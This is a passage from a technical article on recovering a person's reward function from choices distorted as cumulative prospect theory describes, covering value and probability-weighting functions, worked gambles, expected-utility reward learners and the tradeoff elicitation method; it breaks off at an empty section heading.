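# Inferring a Person's Reward Function from Choices Distorted as Prospect Theory Describes

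## How prospect theory distorts choices, and the inverse problem this creates

Prospect theory describes how people actually choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect Theory* after finding that people depart systematically from expected utility theory, the standard account of such choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and they give losses more weight than equal gains. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

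These regularities matter to anyone who uses choices to infer what a person wants. Economists do this when they estimate the utility of money, and machine-learning researchers do it in reward learning, where they fit a reward function (a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is for the person) to the person's choices, comparisons or demonstrations. If prospect theory describes the person, their choices reflect the reward function in distorted form, and recovering it requires a quantitative description of the distortion.

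### What expected utility fails to describe

In expected utility theory a risky option, or prospect, is a list of outcomes x1, ..., xn with probabilities p1, ..., pn. Its worth to the person is

U = p1 u(x1) + ... + pn u(xn),

where u is the person's utility function. Economists usually add two assumptions. Utility attaches to final wealth, so a prospect is acceptable if adding it to one's assets raises expected utility. And u is concave: each further pound adds less than the one before, which makes a sure sum preferable to a gamble with the same average.

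Kahneman and Tversky tested this with questionnaires in which students and university faculty made hypothetical choices between two prospects. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and the median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month at the time. The table gives five pairs of problems.

| Option A | Option B | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for sure | 20% | 80% |
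| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% | 35% |
| 45% chance of 6,000 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 73% | 27% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | sure loss of 3,000 | 92% | 8% |
| 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 42% | 58% |
| after a gift of 1,000: 50% chance of 1,000 more | after the same gift: 500 more for sure | 16% | 84% |
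| after a gift of 2,000: 50% chance of losing 1,000 | after the same gift: sure loss of 500 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 5 for sure | 72% | 28% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | sure loss of 5 | 17% | 83% |

The majority choices in the first two rows contradict expected utility theory. If u(0) = 0, preferring the sure 3,000 means that u(3,000) is more than 0.80 of u(4,000). The second problem divides both probabilities of winning by four, which under expected utility should not change the preference. Yet most people now choose the 4,000, which requires u(3,000) to be less than 0.80 of u(4,000). No utility function satisfies both conditions, and more than half of the respondents violated the theory in this pair of problems. A similar reversal occurs with the 6,000 and 3,000 prospects, where the ratio of the two probabilities stays at one half but the majority preference switches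 once both are tiny.

Preferences reverse for losses. People who avoid risk to secure a gain will take a risk to escape a sure loss, which contradicts a utility function that is concave everywhere. The choices in the two problems with a gift are even harder to reconcile with such a function, because people choose differently even though both problems offer the same final wealth, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people attach value to changes in wealth, and they made this central to their theory. The last two rows show the appeal of lottery tickets and insurance, which they attributed to the extra weight people give to very small probabilities.

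Kahneman and Tversky conceded that there are reasons to doubt evidence from hypothetical questions. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) partly addresses this doubt by citing an experiment that Kachelmeier and Shehata ran in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. Even at those stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value.

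### The cumulative version in full

The same 1992 paper replaced the original theory with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which handles prospects with any number of outcomes. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) characterises a decision maker under CPT by a reference point, a utility function around it, and two probability weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses.

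The reference point, r0 from here on, is the level against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. Often it is what the person has now, but it can be an expectation or an aspiration, and it may vary between people and contexts. Write x for the difference between the outcome and r0. The value function v then turns x into felt value:

v(x) = x^alpha for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −lambda (−x)^beta for x < 0

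When alpha and beta are below 1, the curve flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions, so going from 100 to 200 matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. Lambda measures loss aversion, the greater weight people give to a loss than to an equal gain. When alpha and beta are equal, a loss weighs exactly lambda times as much as an equal gain.

A second function, w, turns a stated probability into the weight it gets in choice. Tversky and Kahneman used, for gains,

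w+(p) = p^gamma / [p^gamma + (1 − p)^gamma]^(1/gamma),

and for losses the same formula, w−(p), with delta in place of gamma. At gamma = 1 the weight equals the probability. Below 1, over the range that people's choices suggest, the curve rises steeply near 0 and near 1 and is shallow in between. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another one-parameter form from axioms. In the present notation it is

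w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^gamma), with gamma between 0 and 1.

This curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, for every value of gamma, because −ln(1/e) is 1 and every power of 1 is 1. Smaller probabilities get too much weight and larger ones too little. The shape does not seem to be an artefact of the formulas. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* describes tests that do not depend on the form of the value function, and their results suggest a curve that is concave below about 0.40 and convex above it.

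The weighting function w describes how much a probability counts in a person's choices, which is separate from how likely they think the event is. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a person can know that a fair coin has a probability of one half and still choose as if that probability counted for less. Later writers blur this distinction. For instance, Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, describe w as capturing a tendency to overestimate rare events. The distinction matters for inferring rewards because asking people how likely they think an event is will not reveal w.

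We still need to combine v and w. Weighting each probability separately, the obvious method, gives wrong results when there are many outcomes. Take a prospect with ten possible gains between 100 and 109, each with probability 0.1. With gamma at 0.61, each gain gets a weight of about 0.186, so the weights add up to 1.86 and the prospect is valued above a sure 110, even though 110 is more than any of the ten gains. This error is called a violation of stochastic dominance.

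CPT avoids it by ranking the outcomes and weighting cumulative probabilities. The decision weight of a gain is

w+(probability of that gain or a better one) − w+(probability of a strictly better one),

and the decision weight of a loss is

w−(probability of that loss or a worse one) − w−(probability of a strictly worse one).

The CPT value V of a prospect is the sum, over its outcomes, of the decision weight times v of the outcome. If all outcomes are gains, the weights add up to 1 and the problem with the ten gains disappears. The weights need not add up to 1 if the prospect mixes gains and losses.

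Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. The player receives the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd, so the outcomes are −5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6, each with probability 1/6. The weight of the 6 is w+(1/6), that of the 4 is w+(1/3) − w+(1/6), and that of the 2 is w+(1/2) − w+(1/3). With their estimate of gamma, given below, these weights are about 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08. The three gains are equally likely, but the largest gets more than half of the total weight on gains. Among the losses, the −5 likewise gets the most weight.

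The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom attended three one-hour sessions. On a typical trial a computer showed a prospect beside a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the prospect and each amount. The point where the choices switched gave the prospect's cash equivalent. Fitting the formulas to each student separately, Tversky and Kahneman found these medians:

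| Parameter | Role | Median |
|---|---|---|
| alpha | curvature for gains | 0.88 |
| beta | curvature for losses | 0.88 |
| lambda | loss aversion | 2.25 |
| gamma | probability weighting, gains | 0.61 |
| delta | probability weighting, losses | 0.69 |

With these values, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 99% chance gets only 0.91. Together the parameters produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern, in which people take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

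### One gamble, worked forward

Suppose someone offers a person an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50. The average result is a gain of 25. In this example, the reference point is the person's present wealth and the parameters are the 1992 medians.

The felt value of the gain is 100^0.88, about 57.5. The felt value of the loss is −2.25 × 50^0.88, about −70.4. There is only one gain and one loss, so each decision weight is simply w of one half: w+(0.5) is about 0.42 and w−(0.5) about 0.45. Hence

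V = 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 70.4 ≈ −7.7.

Refusing has a value of 0, so the person refuses. The gamble is about as unattractive as a sure loss of 4. With the possible win still at 100, the person would accept the gamble only if the possible loss were about 36 or less.

V is negative here mainly because of loss aversion. It rises to about +10 if lambda is set to 1, but is still negative, at −6.4, if only the true probabilities are restored. Loss aversion also decides the choice in a slightly richer example from Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*. A person can take a 95% chance of winning 20 euros, or a riskier bet with a 51% chance of winning 50, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing 5. The risky bet has the higher average, 23.3 against 19, but the lower CPT value, 10.19 against 11.07 on their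 calculation (the 1992 medians put the first figure nearer 9.4). Without loss aversion, the risky bet would have a slightly higher CPT value, so aversion to losing only 5 euros is enough to reverse the choice.

For an even chance of winning 100 or nothing, the median parameters imply a cash equivalent of 37, close to the students' median answer of 36. The match is worse when losses are possible. Tversky and Kahneman also asked how large a win would make up for an even chance of losing 50, and the median answer was 101. A gamble with that win is almost exactly the one above, so the typical student was close to indifferent to it. The fitted parameters imply that the win would have to be about 137. To reproduce the answer of 101 without changing the other parameters, lambda would have to be about 1.7. The example therefore shows how the formulas work but overstates how firmly these students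 would have refused the gamble.

### Noisy choice

So far we have assumed that the person always picks the option with the higher V, but real people do not. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, gathered eight papers in which participants faced the same pair of prospects more than once, and found that they reversed their choice in roughly 10 to 30% of cases. In data from 1951 that Stott reproduces, one participant could win x cents with a probability of about one third and otherwise lose 5 cents. He always declined when x was 5 or 7, always accepted when it was 16, and accepted gradually more often as x rose in between.

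A common way to model this is the logistic choice rule, also known as the logit rule:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kappa [V(A) − V(B)])).

Kappa is the choice sensitivity. At kappa = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and when kappa is large the person almost always chooses the one with the higher V. In the even-chance gamble V(A) − V(B) is −7.7, so the probability of accepting is 32% if kappa is 0.1 and 2% if kappa is 0.5. Stott fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule to the choices of individual participants. The most predictive combination used a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter w and the logistic rule. He also found that the best form for one component depended on the forms chosen for the others, so the ranking does not show which form is best for each component on its own.

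Kappa can only be interpreted relative to the scale of V. If both stakes of the gamble are multiplied by ten, to a win of 1,000 or a loss of 500, V becomes about −59. With kappa still at 0.1, the chance of accepting falls from 32% to 0.3%. An analyst who fits one kappa to small and large stakes together therefore assumes that people become far more consistent as the stakes rise.

Noise in a person's choices can help inference, because the frequency of refusal over many repetitions carries information about how far V is below zero. A single deterministic refusal shows only that V is negative.

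### The inverse problem

Everything above runs forward, from a known reward to a predicted choice. Reward learning has to run the other way. Write R(o) for the underlying reward of outcome o: how good o is for the person before any prospect-theoretic distortion. The analyst sees the options, their stated probabilities and the choices, and wants R. But R enters the choices only through

V = sum over outcomes of (decision weight) × v(R(o) − r0),

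with the decision weights computed from w. To get back to R one has to undo both functions, a calculation known here as the inverse transformation.

The even-chance gamble shows what is at stake. Assume that money is the reward, pound for pound, and that the person follows the 1992 medians. An analyst varies the possible loss and finds that the person stops accepting at about 36. If the analyst believes that people maximise expected utility, the conclusion must be that losing 36 is as bad for this person as winning 100 is good. By assumption it is only about a third as bad. An analyst who knows the parameters can remove the error, since under CPT the ratio of win to loss at the switching point is

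(lambda × w−(0.5) / w+(0.5))^(1/alpha),

when alpha and beta are equal. For the medians this is about 2.74, the ratio of 100 to 36. An analyst who does not know the parameters has a single number from which to recover three influences and the reward. A person with no loss aversion at all, for whom losing money really is that bad, could switch at the same point, and whether a wider range of questions can tell these two people apart is a large question in its own right.

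The reference point, r0, adds another difficulty because no one observes it. Kahneman and Tversky describe a person who has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now have either 1,000 for sure or an even chance of 2,000. If the person has come to terms with the loss, both options are gains. The 1992 medians then give values of about 437 for the sure sum and 338 for the gamble, so the person takes the sure sum. A person who still measures from the old level of wealth sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000. The values are now about −982 and −821, so the person takes the gamble. The money and its underlying reward are the same in both cases, and only r0 differs. An analyst who assumes the wrong r0 will therefore mistake its effect on the choice for evidence about the reward.

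This description covers two different problems, which the literature does not always distinguish. In one, familiar from economics and psychology, the analyst knows that the outcomes are sums of money, such as +100 and −50, and wants to infer their utility to the person. The power curve v in Tversky and Kahneman's formulas already represents that utility. There is no separate reward function R to infer unless the analyst has some reason to distinguish what money is worth to the person from how the person reacts to gains and losses.

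In the other, which is closer to machine learning, features describe the outcomes and the unknown is a reward over those features. For example, a patient might choose between treatments that differ in pain relief, drowsiness and cost. The analyst might write R(o) as a weighted sum of the three and try to learn the weights. Here v acts on the reward, which can't be observed directly from the options. The 1992 parameters describe reactions to dollars, so applying them to a reward scale assumes that they also describe reactions to reward. Lepel and Barakat do something similar when they take the CPT value of the total reward that a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial which actions bring reward) collects, with 0.88 and 2.25 as their running example. They still study the forward problem, supposing that v and w are known, for instance from surveys or behavioural studies,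 and leave the inference of preferences to future work.

The lack of a natural unit for reward does little harm. If alpha equals beta, multiplying every R(o) − r0 by a positive constant multiplies every V by a power of that constant, so the ranking of options stays the same and a different kappa compensates for the change of scale. The choice of zero, however, matters under CPT. Adding 10 to the reward of every outcome while r0 stays fixed can turn losses into gains and so change the predicted choices. Under expected utility, the same addition changes no choice, so the learner can put the zero wherever it is convenient.

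The simplest way to infer the reward is to ignore the distortion and fit a reward as if the person maximised expected utility. One can also choose questions so that the distortion cancels out of the answers, or correct the answers using values of v and w taken from elsewhere. The most ambitious approach is to estimate both the distortion and the reward from the same choices. Each of these methods becomes harder when the data are sequences of decisions, in which one choice affects the options for the next.

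## Learning rewards as if people maximised expected utility

Most reward learning ignores the distortion and treats departures from expected utility as occasional slips. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, argue against this assumption for choices under risk, but note that it is popular in robotics because it is simple. Simplicity is an advantage because each extra parameter takes data to estimate, and many of the questions researchers ask people involve little or no risk.

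### Comparisons and demonstrations

The simplest data are comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is the logistic rule with expected reward in place of the CPT value V. For the patient whose treatments differ in pain relief, drowsiness and cost, the learner uses the stated probabilities to average each feature over a treatment's possible outcomes. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the expected reward is the same weighted sum of their averages. The learner can then estimate the weights by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two treatments' averages, and the computation can't get stuck at a local maximum of the likelihood that is lower than the global one.

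Suppose two treatments differ only in average pain relief, by one point, and the patient picks the better one 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so kappa times the weight on pain relief is about 1. Researchers cannot estimate kappa and the weights separately from comparisons, and many set kappa to 1, which leaves three numbers to estimate. A CPT learner must estimate the same three, plus alpha, beta, lambda, gamma, delta and r0.

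In a demonstration the person acts and the learner watches. Here the standard assumption is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. In a task with several steps, let Q(s, a) be the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. Then

P(a in state s) = exp(kappa × Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(kappa × Q(s, b)) over all actions b).

The learner takes a candidate reward function, computes Q for it, and multiplies the probabilities of the actions the person took. It repeats this for other candidates and favours those that make the observed actions likely. This method assumes expected utility because Q averages over possible next outcomes using their true probabilities.

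*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a theoretical argument for the Boltzmann model. Suppose we know only that the reward from a person's choices falls short of the best possible by some tolerable amount on average. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond the description itself. A smaller tolerable shortfall corresponds to a higher kappa. The argument is sound about noise, but it takes the reward of each option as given, and an analyst who computes that reward by averaging over uncertain outcomes has already assumed expected utility.

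### How much a single noise parameter can absorb

Defenders of the simple model can reply that it doesn't have to be true, because if kappa is low enough, the learner treats a person's biases as noise and does not infer too much from them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this with simulated people in small grid worlds. They first estimated kappa from 20 pieces of feedback about known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more.

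Fitting kappa led to better rewards than setting it to 1 for people who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, who act as if good outcomes were more likely than they are. Even where it helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better. Ghosal and colleagues did not simulate prospect theory, but of the three biases they did simulate, optimism is the closest to probability weighting because it changes how much each possible outcome counts. The fitted kappa's failure with optimists therefore suggests that fitting kappa may not compensate for w either.

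They also found that setting kappa too low is safer than setting it too high. If a person picks an option whose reward is 2 units below the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−2 kappa). This bound is 0.14 when kappa is 1 and 0.00005 when kappa is 5, so a learner that sets kappa to 5 nearly rules out the true reward after one such mistake.

In a study with seven real users, fitting kappa improved inference from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost optimally. This supports using Bradley-Terry for easy comparisons, though the sample was small and each comparison was between two definite routes, with no gamble.

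### What the learner infers about a collision

Now give the same learner a person who follows prospect theory. A collision costs this person 1,000, and one route carries a 1% chance of it. The other route is safe but involves a certain loss, s, such as a delay. The reference point is having no loss at all. With the 1992 medians, the person is indifferent between the routes when

lambda × s^0.88 = w−(0.01) × lambda × 1,000^0.88.

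The weight w−(0.01) is about 0.0397, which gives s ≈ 25.55. The expected-utility learner takes a 1% chance of a collision to be as bad as a sure loss of 25.55, divides that loss by 0.01, and infers that a collision is a loss of 2,555, about two and a half times the true value. Probability weighting alone would have raised the estimate to nearly 4,000, but the curvature of v partly offsets it.

More answers of the same kind only make the learner surer of the wrong figure. Questions with a different probability give a different figure:

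| Probability of collision | Sure loss the person accepts to avoid it | Cost the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.39 | 4,387 |
| 1% | 25.55 | 2,555 |
| 10% | 133.6 | 1,336 |
| 50% | 407.6 | 815 |
| 90% | 748.4 | 832 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A learner trained only on choices about 1% risks will accurately predict this person's other choices about 1% risks. But if it must then plan around an even chance of a collision, it will predict that the person would give up as much as 1,277 to avoid it, when they would give up only 408. Accurate predictions about familiar choices therefore don't prove that the learned reward is right.

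Lambda appears on both sides of the equation above and cancels, so the person's loss aversion has no effect on the estimate. That happens because both routes involve only losses. Suppose instead that the learner asks how large a payment would persuade the person to take the risk. The person now faces a 99% chance of gaining g and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and is indifferent when

w+(0.99) × g^0.88 = lambda × w−(0.01) × 1,000^0.88.

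Lambda now appears on only one side of the equation. The solution is g ≈ 71.3, which an expected-utility learner multiplies by 99 to infer a cost of about 7,060. With lambda at 1, g would be 28.4 and the inferred cost about 2,810. The same person therefore appears to value the same collision at 2,555 when asked one way and 7,060 when asked the other, so no single cost fits both answers.

### Simulated biases and the cost of ignoring them

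In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined a wider range of biases. They used simulated people because no one knows a real person's true reward function. They produced each bias by altering one part of the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the value of the states that may follow. The biases include Boltzmann noise, an illusion of control over random events, optimism and pessimism, attention to the peak reward only, and several kinds of short-sightedness.

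One of the biases, the "prospect bias", is inspired by Kahneman and Tversky. It replaces a positive reward r with log(1 + r) and a negative one with −c × log(1 + |r|), where c serves as lambda. This captures loss aversion and the flattening of v, with the reference point fixed at zero. It leaves out probability weighting, which is what gave the 1% chance of a collision extra weight.

Chan and colleagues first gave the learner the correct model of each bias. In random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, every bias except prospect bias could, at the right strength, make the reward easier to infer than it was from a perfectly rational person. This is because rational people may behave identically under many different rewards. In a driving example, a simulated driver wants to merge into a lane with two other cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead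 merged between the cars however much they cared about speed. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference. There were four possible rewards, so the learner could gain at most 1.386 units of information. It gained 0.696 from the short-sighted driver and 0.004 from the far-sighted one.

Prospect bias probably did not help because a person who has it behaves exactly like a rational person with a different reward. A learner that knows the bias can recover the true reward from that different one, but the person's behaviour need not be more varied. Full CPT also distorts probabilities through w, so this result does not settle whether a known w would make choices more informative.

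They then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with kappa set to 10, whatever the person's actual bias. The harm to inference was much larger than the earlier differences between biases, and the learner could end up worse off than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby small reward because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner infers that the larger reward is not worth much more. In many cases, it was enough for the learner to assume the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

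This result looks much less favourable to the simple model than the conclusion Ghosal and colleagues reached a year later. The difference is partly because Chan and colleagues fixed kappa at a high value, and overestimating kappa does more harm than underestimating it. Fitting kappa would probably have prevented some of the overconfidence, but it would not have shown in which direction the person's choices were biased.

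### Tests with people

Kwon and colleagues tested the two models of choice against the choices of real participants. Both models used the logistic rule, one with expected reward and the other with CPT value. They measured accuracy as the logarithm of the divergence between predicted and observed choice proportions, so a more negative number means a more accurate prediction.

In the first study, 30 people recruited online imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them 500 dollars, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped in every condition, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating had the higher expected reward. Overall, the CPT model scored −5.7 and the expected-reward model −3.3, where lower is better. The CPT model's advantage came entirely from the 5% conditions. When the chance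 of a red light was 95%, stopping had the higher expected reward, and the two models did equally well.

In the second study, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. The CPT model scored −8.7, against −1.3 for the other model. Ten other people then built towers with the real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. They finished sooner when the robot used the CPT model, because it reached for the wrong cup less often.

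The gap in the tower study is less impressive than it looks. An expected-reward model can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average, so at best it predicts an even split. The CPT model has several more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues tested it on the same proportions they had fitted it to. The usual parameters don't explain the result either. With the median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, the unstable tower has a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so a typical participant in that study should have preferred the unstable tower.

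Another experiment avoids this problem. Seventeen people played two maze games, and the researchers fitted both models to one game and tested them on the other. CPT again predicted better. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 took a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2, a choice that the 1992 medians do predict. In all these studies, however, Kwon and colleagues knew the rewards and predicted choices. The results are evidence that the simple model misdescribes people under risk, but they do not measure how far off a reward inferred with it would be.

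These experiments are from 2020, and the later ones are less decisive. Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, asked 82 people to choose among three paths through a supermarket, where faster paths carried a higher risk of being coughed at by sick shoppers. Most people did not choose as expected risk predicted, and CPT came closest to their choices. But the researchers scored CPT by taking the smallest of three deviations, including the deviation from expected risk, so CPT could not have scored worse than expected risk.

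In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten people reach for a target while holding the handle of a robot that sometimes pushed them sideways. A screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Some participants braced more often as the probability rose, and others braced almost regardless of it. Lin and colleagues attribute the second pattern to strong risk aversion. Yet in their model, with success worth 1 and failure −1, bracing against a 10% risk brings an expected benefit of 0.2. If the effort of bracing subtracts less than 0.2 for someone, they should always brace, even if they don't distort probabilities.

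### When the simple model is good enough

The expected-utility learner is safest when people choose between certain outcomes. The value function v always rises with the reward, so a person who follows prospect theory ranks certain outcomes in the same order as R, whatever the person's parameters. The strength of a preference is less reliable. With the 1992 median parameters, the difference between losing 10 and losing 20 counts 2.25 times as much as the difference between gaining 10 and gaining 20. A learner that infers strength from how consistently people choose will include this factor in the reward it learns.

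Even when one outcome is nearly certain, an expected-utility learner can make large errors if the rewards it is trying to learn belong to rare outcomes. A person with the median parameters values a 99% chance of 100 at about 90, so the learner would be off by roughly a tenth. In the collision example, the safe outcome was also 99% likely, but the learner was trying to infer how bad a collision would be, and it was off by a factor of two and a half.

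The simple model is also less likely to fail when the options differ greatly. When Kwon and colleagues asked their drivers about cases in which one action had a much higher expected reward, 93% of the choices were optimal. A learner can infer little about the exact size of a reward from such choices, but they may be enough if it only needs to avoid bad mistakes. If a system will face the same risks as in its training questions, the distorted reward can still predict people's choices, as it did for the 1% collision.

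Kwon and colleagues warn that a CPT model may overfit when there are few observations. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that the simple learner also chose better actions than a CPT learner when simulated users really did maximise expected utility. With only a handful of answers, a stable but somewhat wrong estimate may be closer to the truth than an unstable one from the right model. That advantage fades as answers accumulate, because more data reduce the instability but not the error from ignoring the distortion.

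## Asking questions in which the distortion cancels

The collision estimates went wrong because every answer depended on both how bad the person considered a collision and how much weight they gave to its probability. An analyst who can choose the questions may be able to separate the two. Choices between certain outcomes avoid the problem, but they show only which outcome the person prefers, not whether losing 1,000 is twice as bad as losing 500 or only slightly worse. A system that must trade one risk against another requires that information.

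Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996) introduced the tradeoff method for measuring such differences. The method uses gambles, but they are arranged so that the decision weights cancel.

### The tradeoff method

The analyst fixes a probability p and two amounts, a and b, where b is larger than a, and picks a starting amount x0. The person compares two gambles. One pays x0 with probability p and otherwise b. The other pays x1 with probability p and otherwise a. The person says how large x1 must be for the two gambles to be equally attractive.

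Suppose all the amounts are gains and x0 is larger than b. In both gambles CPT gives the x amount the weight w+(p) and the other amount the weight 1 − w+(p). Indifference therefore means that

w+(p) v(x1) + [1 − w+(p)] v(a) = w+(p) v(x0) + [1 − w+(p)] v(b),

which rearranges to

v(x1) − v(x0) = [v(b) − v(a)] × [1 − w+(p)] / w+(p).

The analyst draws no conclusion from this yet. The next question puts x1 in the place of x0 and asks for an amount x2. Since p, a and b are the same as before, so is the right-hand side, and

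v(x2) − v(x1) = v(x1) − v(x0).

Each further question adds another step of equal size in v. The method works without the analyst ever learning the value of the right-hand side.

Suppose the chance is even, a = 20, b = 50 and x0 = 100, and the person follows the 1992 medians. Their answers are 148, 199, 250 and 304. If the analyst sets the value of 100 to zero and the value of 304 to one, the values of 148, 199 and 250 are a quarter, a half and three quarters. Someone with the same v who does not distort probabilities would answer 135, 171, 208 and 245, whose values under v are also equally spaced.

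The usual question instead asks the first person what sure sum is as good as an even chance of 304 or 100, and the answer is 182. An analyst who assumes expected utility takes 182 as the midpoint in value, but the true midpoint is 199. The average of 100 and 304 is 202, so this person's value curve is nearly straight over the range, and most of the apparent curvature comes from w.

The distortion cancels only if the x amounts all lie on one side of the reference point and stay above both fixed amounts, or below both, throughout the chain. Otherwise the decision weights change from one question to the next. The person must also give p the same weight each time, but the analyst doesn't need to know p. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the same derivation works for an event such as "the operation succeeds", even if the analyst has no idea how likely the person thinks it is. *Choice-based elicitation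 and decomposition of decision weights for gains and losses* (2005) applied the method to uncertain events of this kind.

### Life years and money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. The participants had only a rough idea of which disease was more likely. With 6 years of life as the starting value, the 41 people with usable answers gave average values of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps between these values grow, so extra years count for a little less as life gets longer.

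The same people then answered more familiar questions about the same range. They named a sure lifespan as good as an even chance of the longest or the shortest, and their average answer was 15.2 years, compared with the tradeoff midpoint of 17.0. Twenty of them also said what chance of the longest lifespan, with 6 years otherwise, would make them give up a sure lifespan equal to the first step of their own chain. That step is a quarter of the way up the value scale, so a person who maximises expected utility would say 25%, but the average answer was 54%.

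A second experiment, with 36 usable participants out of 42, used money. The tradeoff curves for money and for life years had similar shapes, but the familiar questions made people look much more cautious about life years than about money. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that this extra caution comes from departures from expected utility and has little to do with how people value a year of life.

But probability weighting can't be the whole explanation. Under the 1992 formula for gains, a probability of about 18% gets a weight of one quarter, and 18% is even further from 54% than 25% is. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people also pay more attention to probabilities when they have to answer in probabilities. The experiments show clearly that the methods disagree, but the case that the tradeoff answers are right rests mainly on the derivation, since nobody knows these people's true v.

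### Measuring w without a formula

Once the analyst has a chain of outcomes equally spaced in value, a second set of questions can reveal w. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, asked for the probability that makes a gamble between the two ends of the chain as good as getting a point between them for sure. In the invented chain, the person would compare 199 for sure with a gamble that gives 304 with probability p and 100 otherwise. Because 199 is halfway between 100 and 304 in value, indifference means that w+(p) is one half. The person with the 1992 medians would name about 65%. Repeating the question with the other points in the chain gives the probabilities whose weights are a quarter and three quarters.

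With monetary outcomes, Abdellaoui found that v was concave for gains and convex for losses, and that the weighting function was higher for losses than for gains. When he fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to his measurements, he got a gamma of 0.60 and a delta of 0.70, each within 0.01 of the 1992 median. This agreement suggests that the 1992 medians depend little on the power function that Tversky and Kahneman assumed for v.

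Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* (2000), were concerned that the first half of such a procedure asks for amounts and the second half for probabilities, which could shift people's attention between the two. They therefore asked for amounts throughout. For the lower probabilities, the student compared a treatment giving x4 years with probability p and otherwise x3 with another giving x5 years with probability p and otherwise z, and named the z that balanced them. The second treatment gains one step if the p event happens and loses v(x3) − v(z) if it does not, so

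w(p) / [1 − w(p)] = [v(x3) − v(z)] / (one step).

A student who will give up exactly one step to gain one gives p a weight of one half.

Bleichrodt and Pinto's participants were 51 economics students in Barcelona, two of whom they excluded. The value z usually falls between two points of the chain, so they had to fill in the curve there, first with straight lines and then with a fitted power function. The table gives the median weights beside those from the 1992 formula for gains.

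| Probability | Weight with straight lines | Weight with power function | 1992 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.253 | 0.224 | 0.186 |
| 25% | 0.357 | 0.320 | 0.291 |
| 50% | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.421 |
| 75% | 0.668 | 0.630 | 0.568 |
| 90% | 0.707 | 0.677 | 0.712 |

About nine in ten students overweighted the 10% probability and underweighted the 90% one. The method is less free of assumptions than its name suggests, because whether the median student overweights or underweights a 50% probability depends on how the middle of the curve is filled in. Most of the weights are also higher than the 1992 formula implies. Bleichrodt and Pinto suggest that the students may have seen every lifespan in the study as a loss, since each was shorter than a young person expects to live. If so, even using a method that cancels w requires knowing where r0 is.

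### Linking losses to gains

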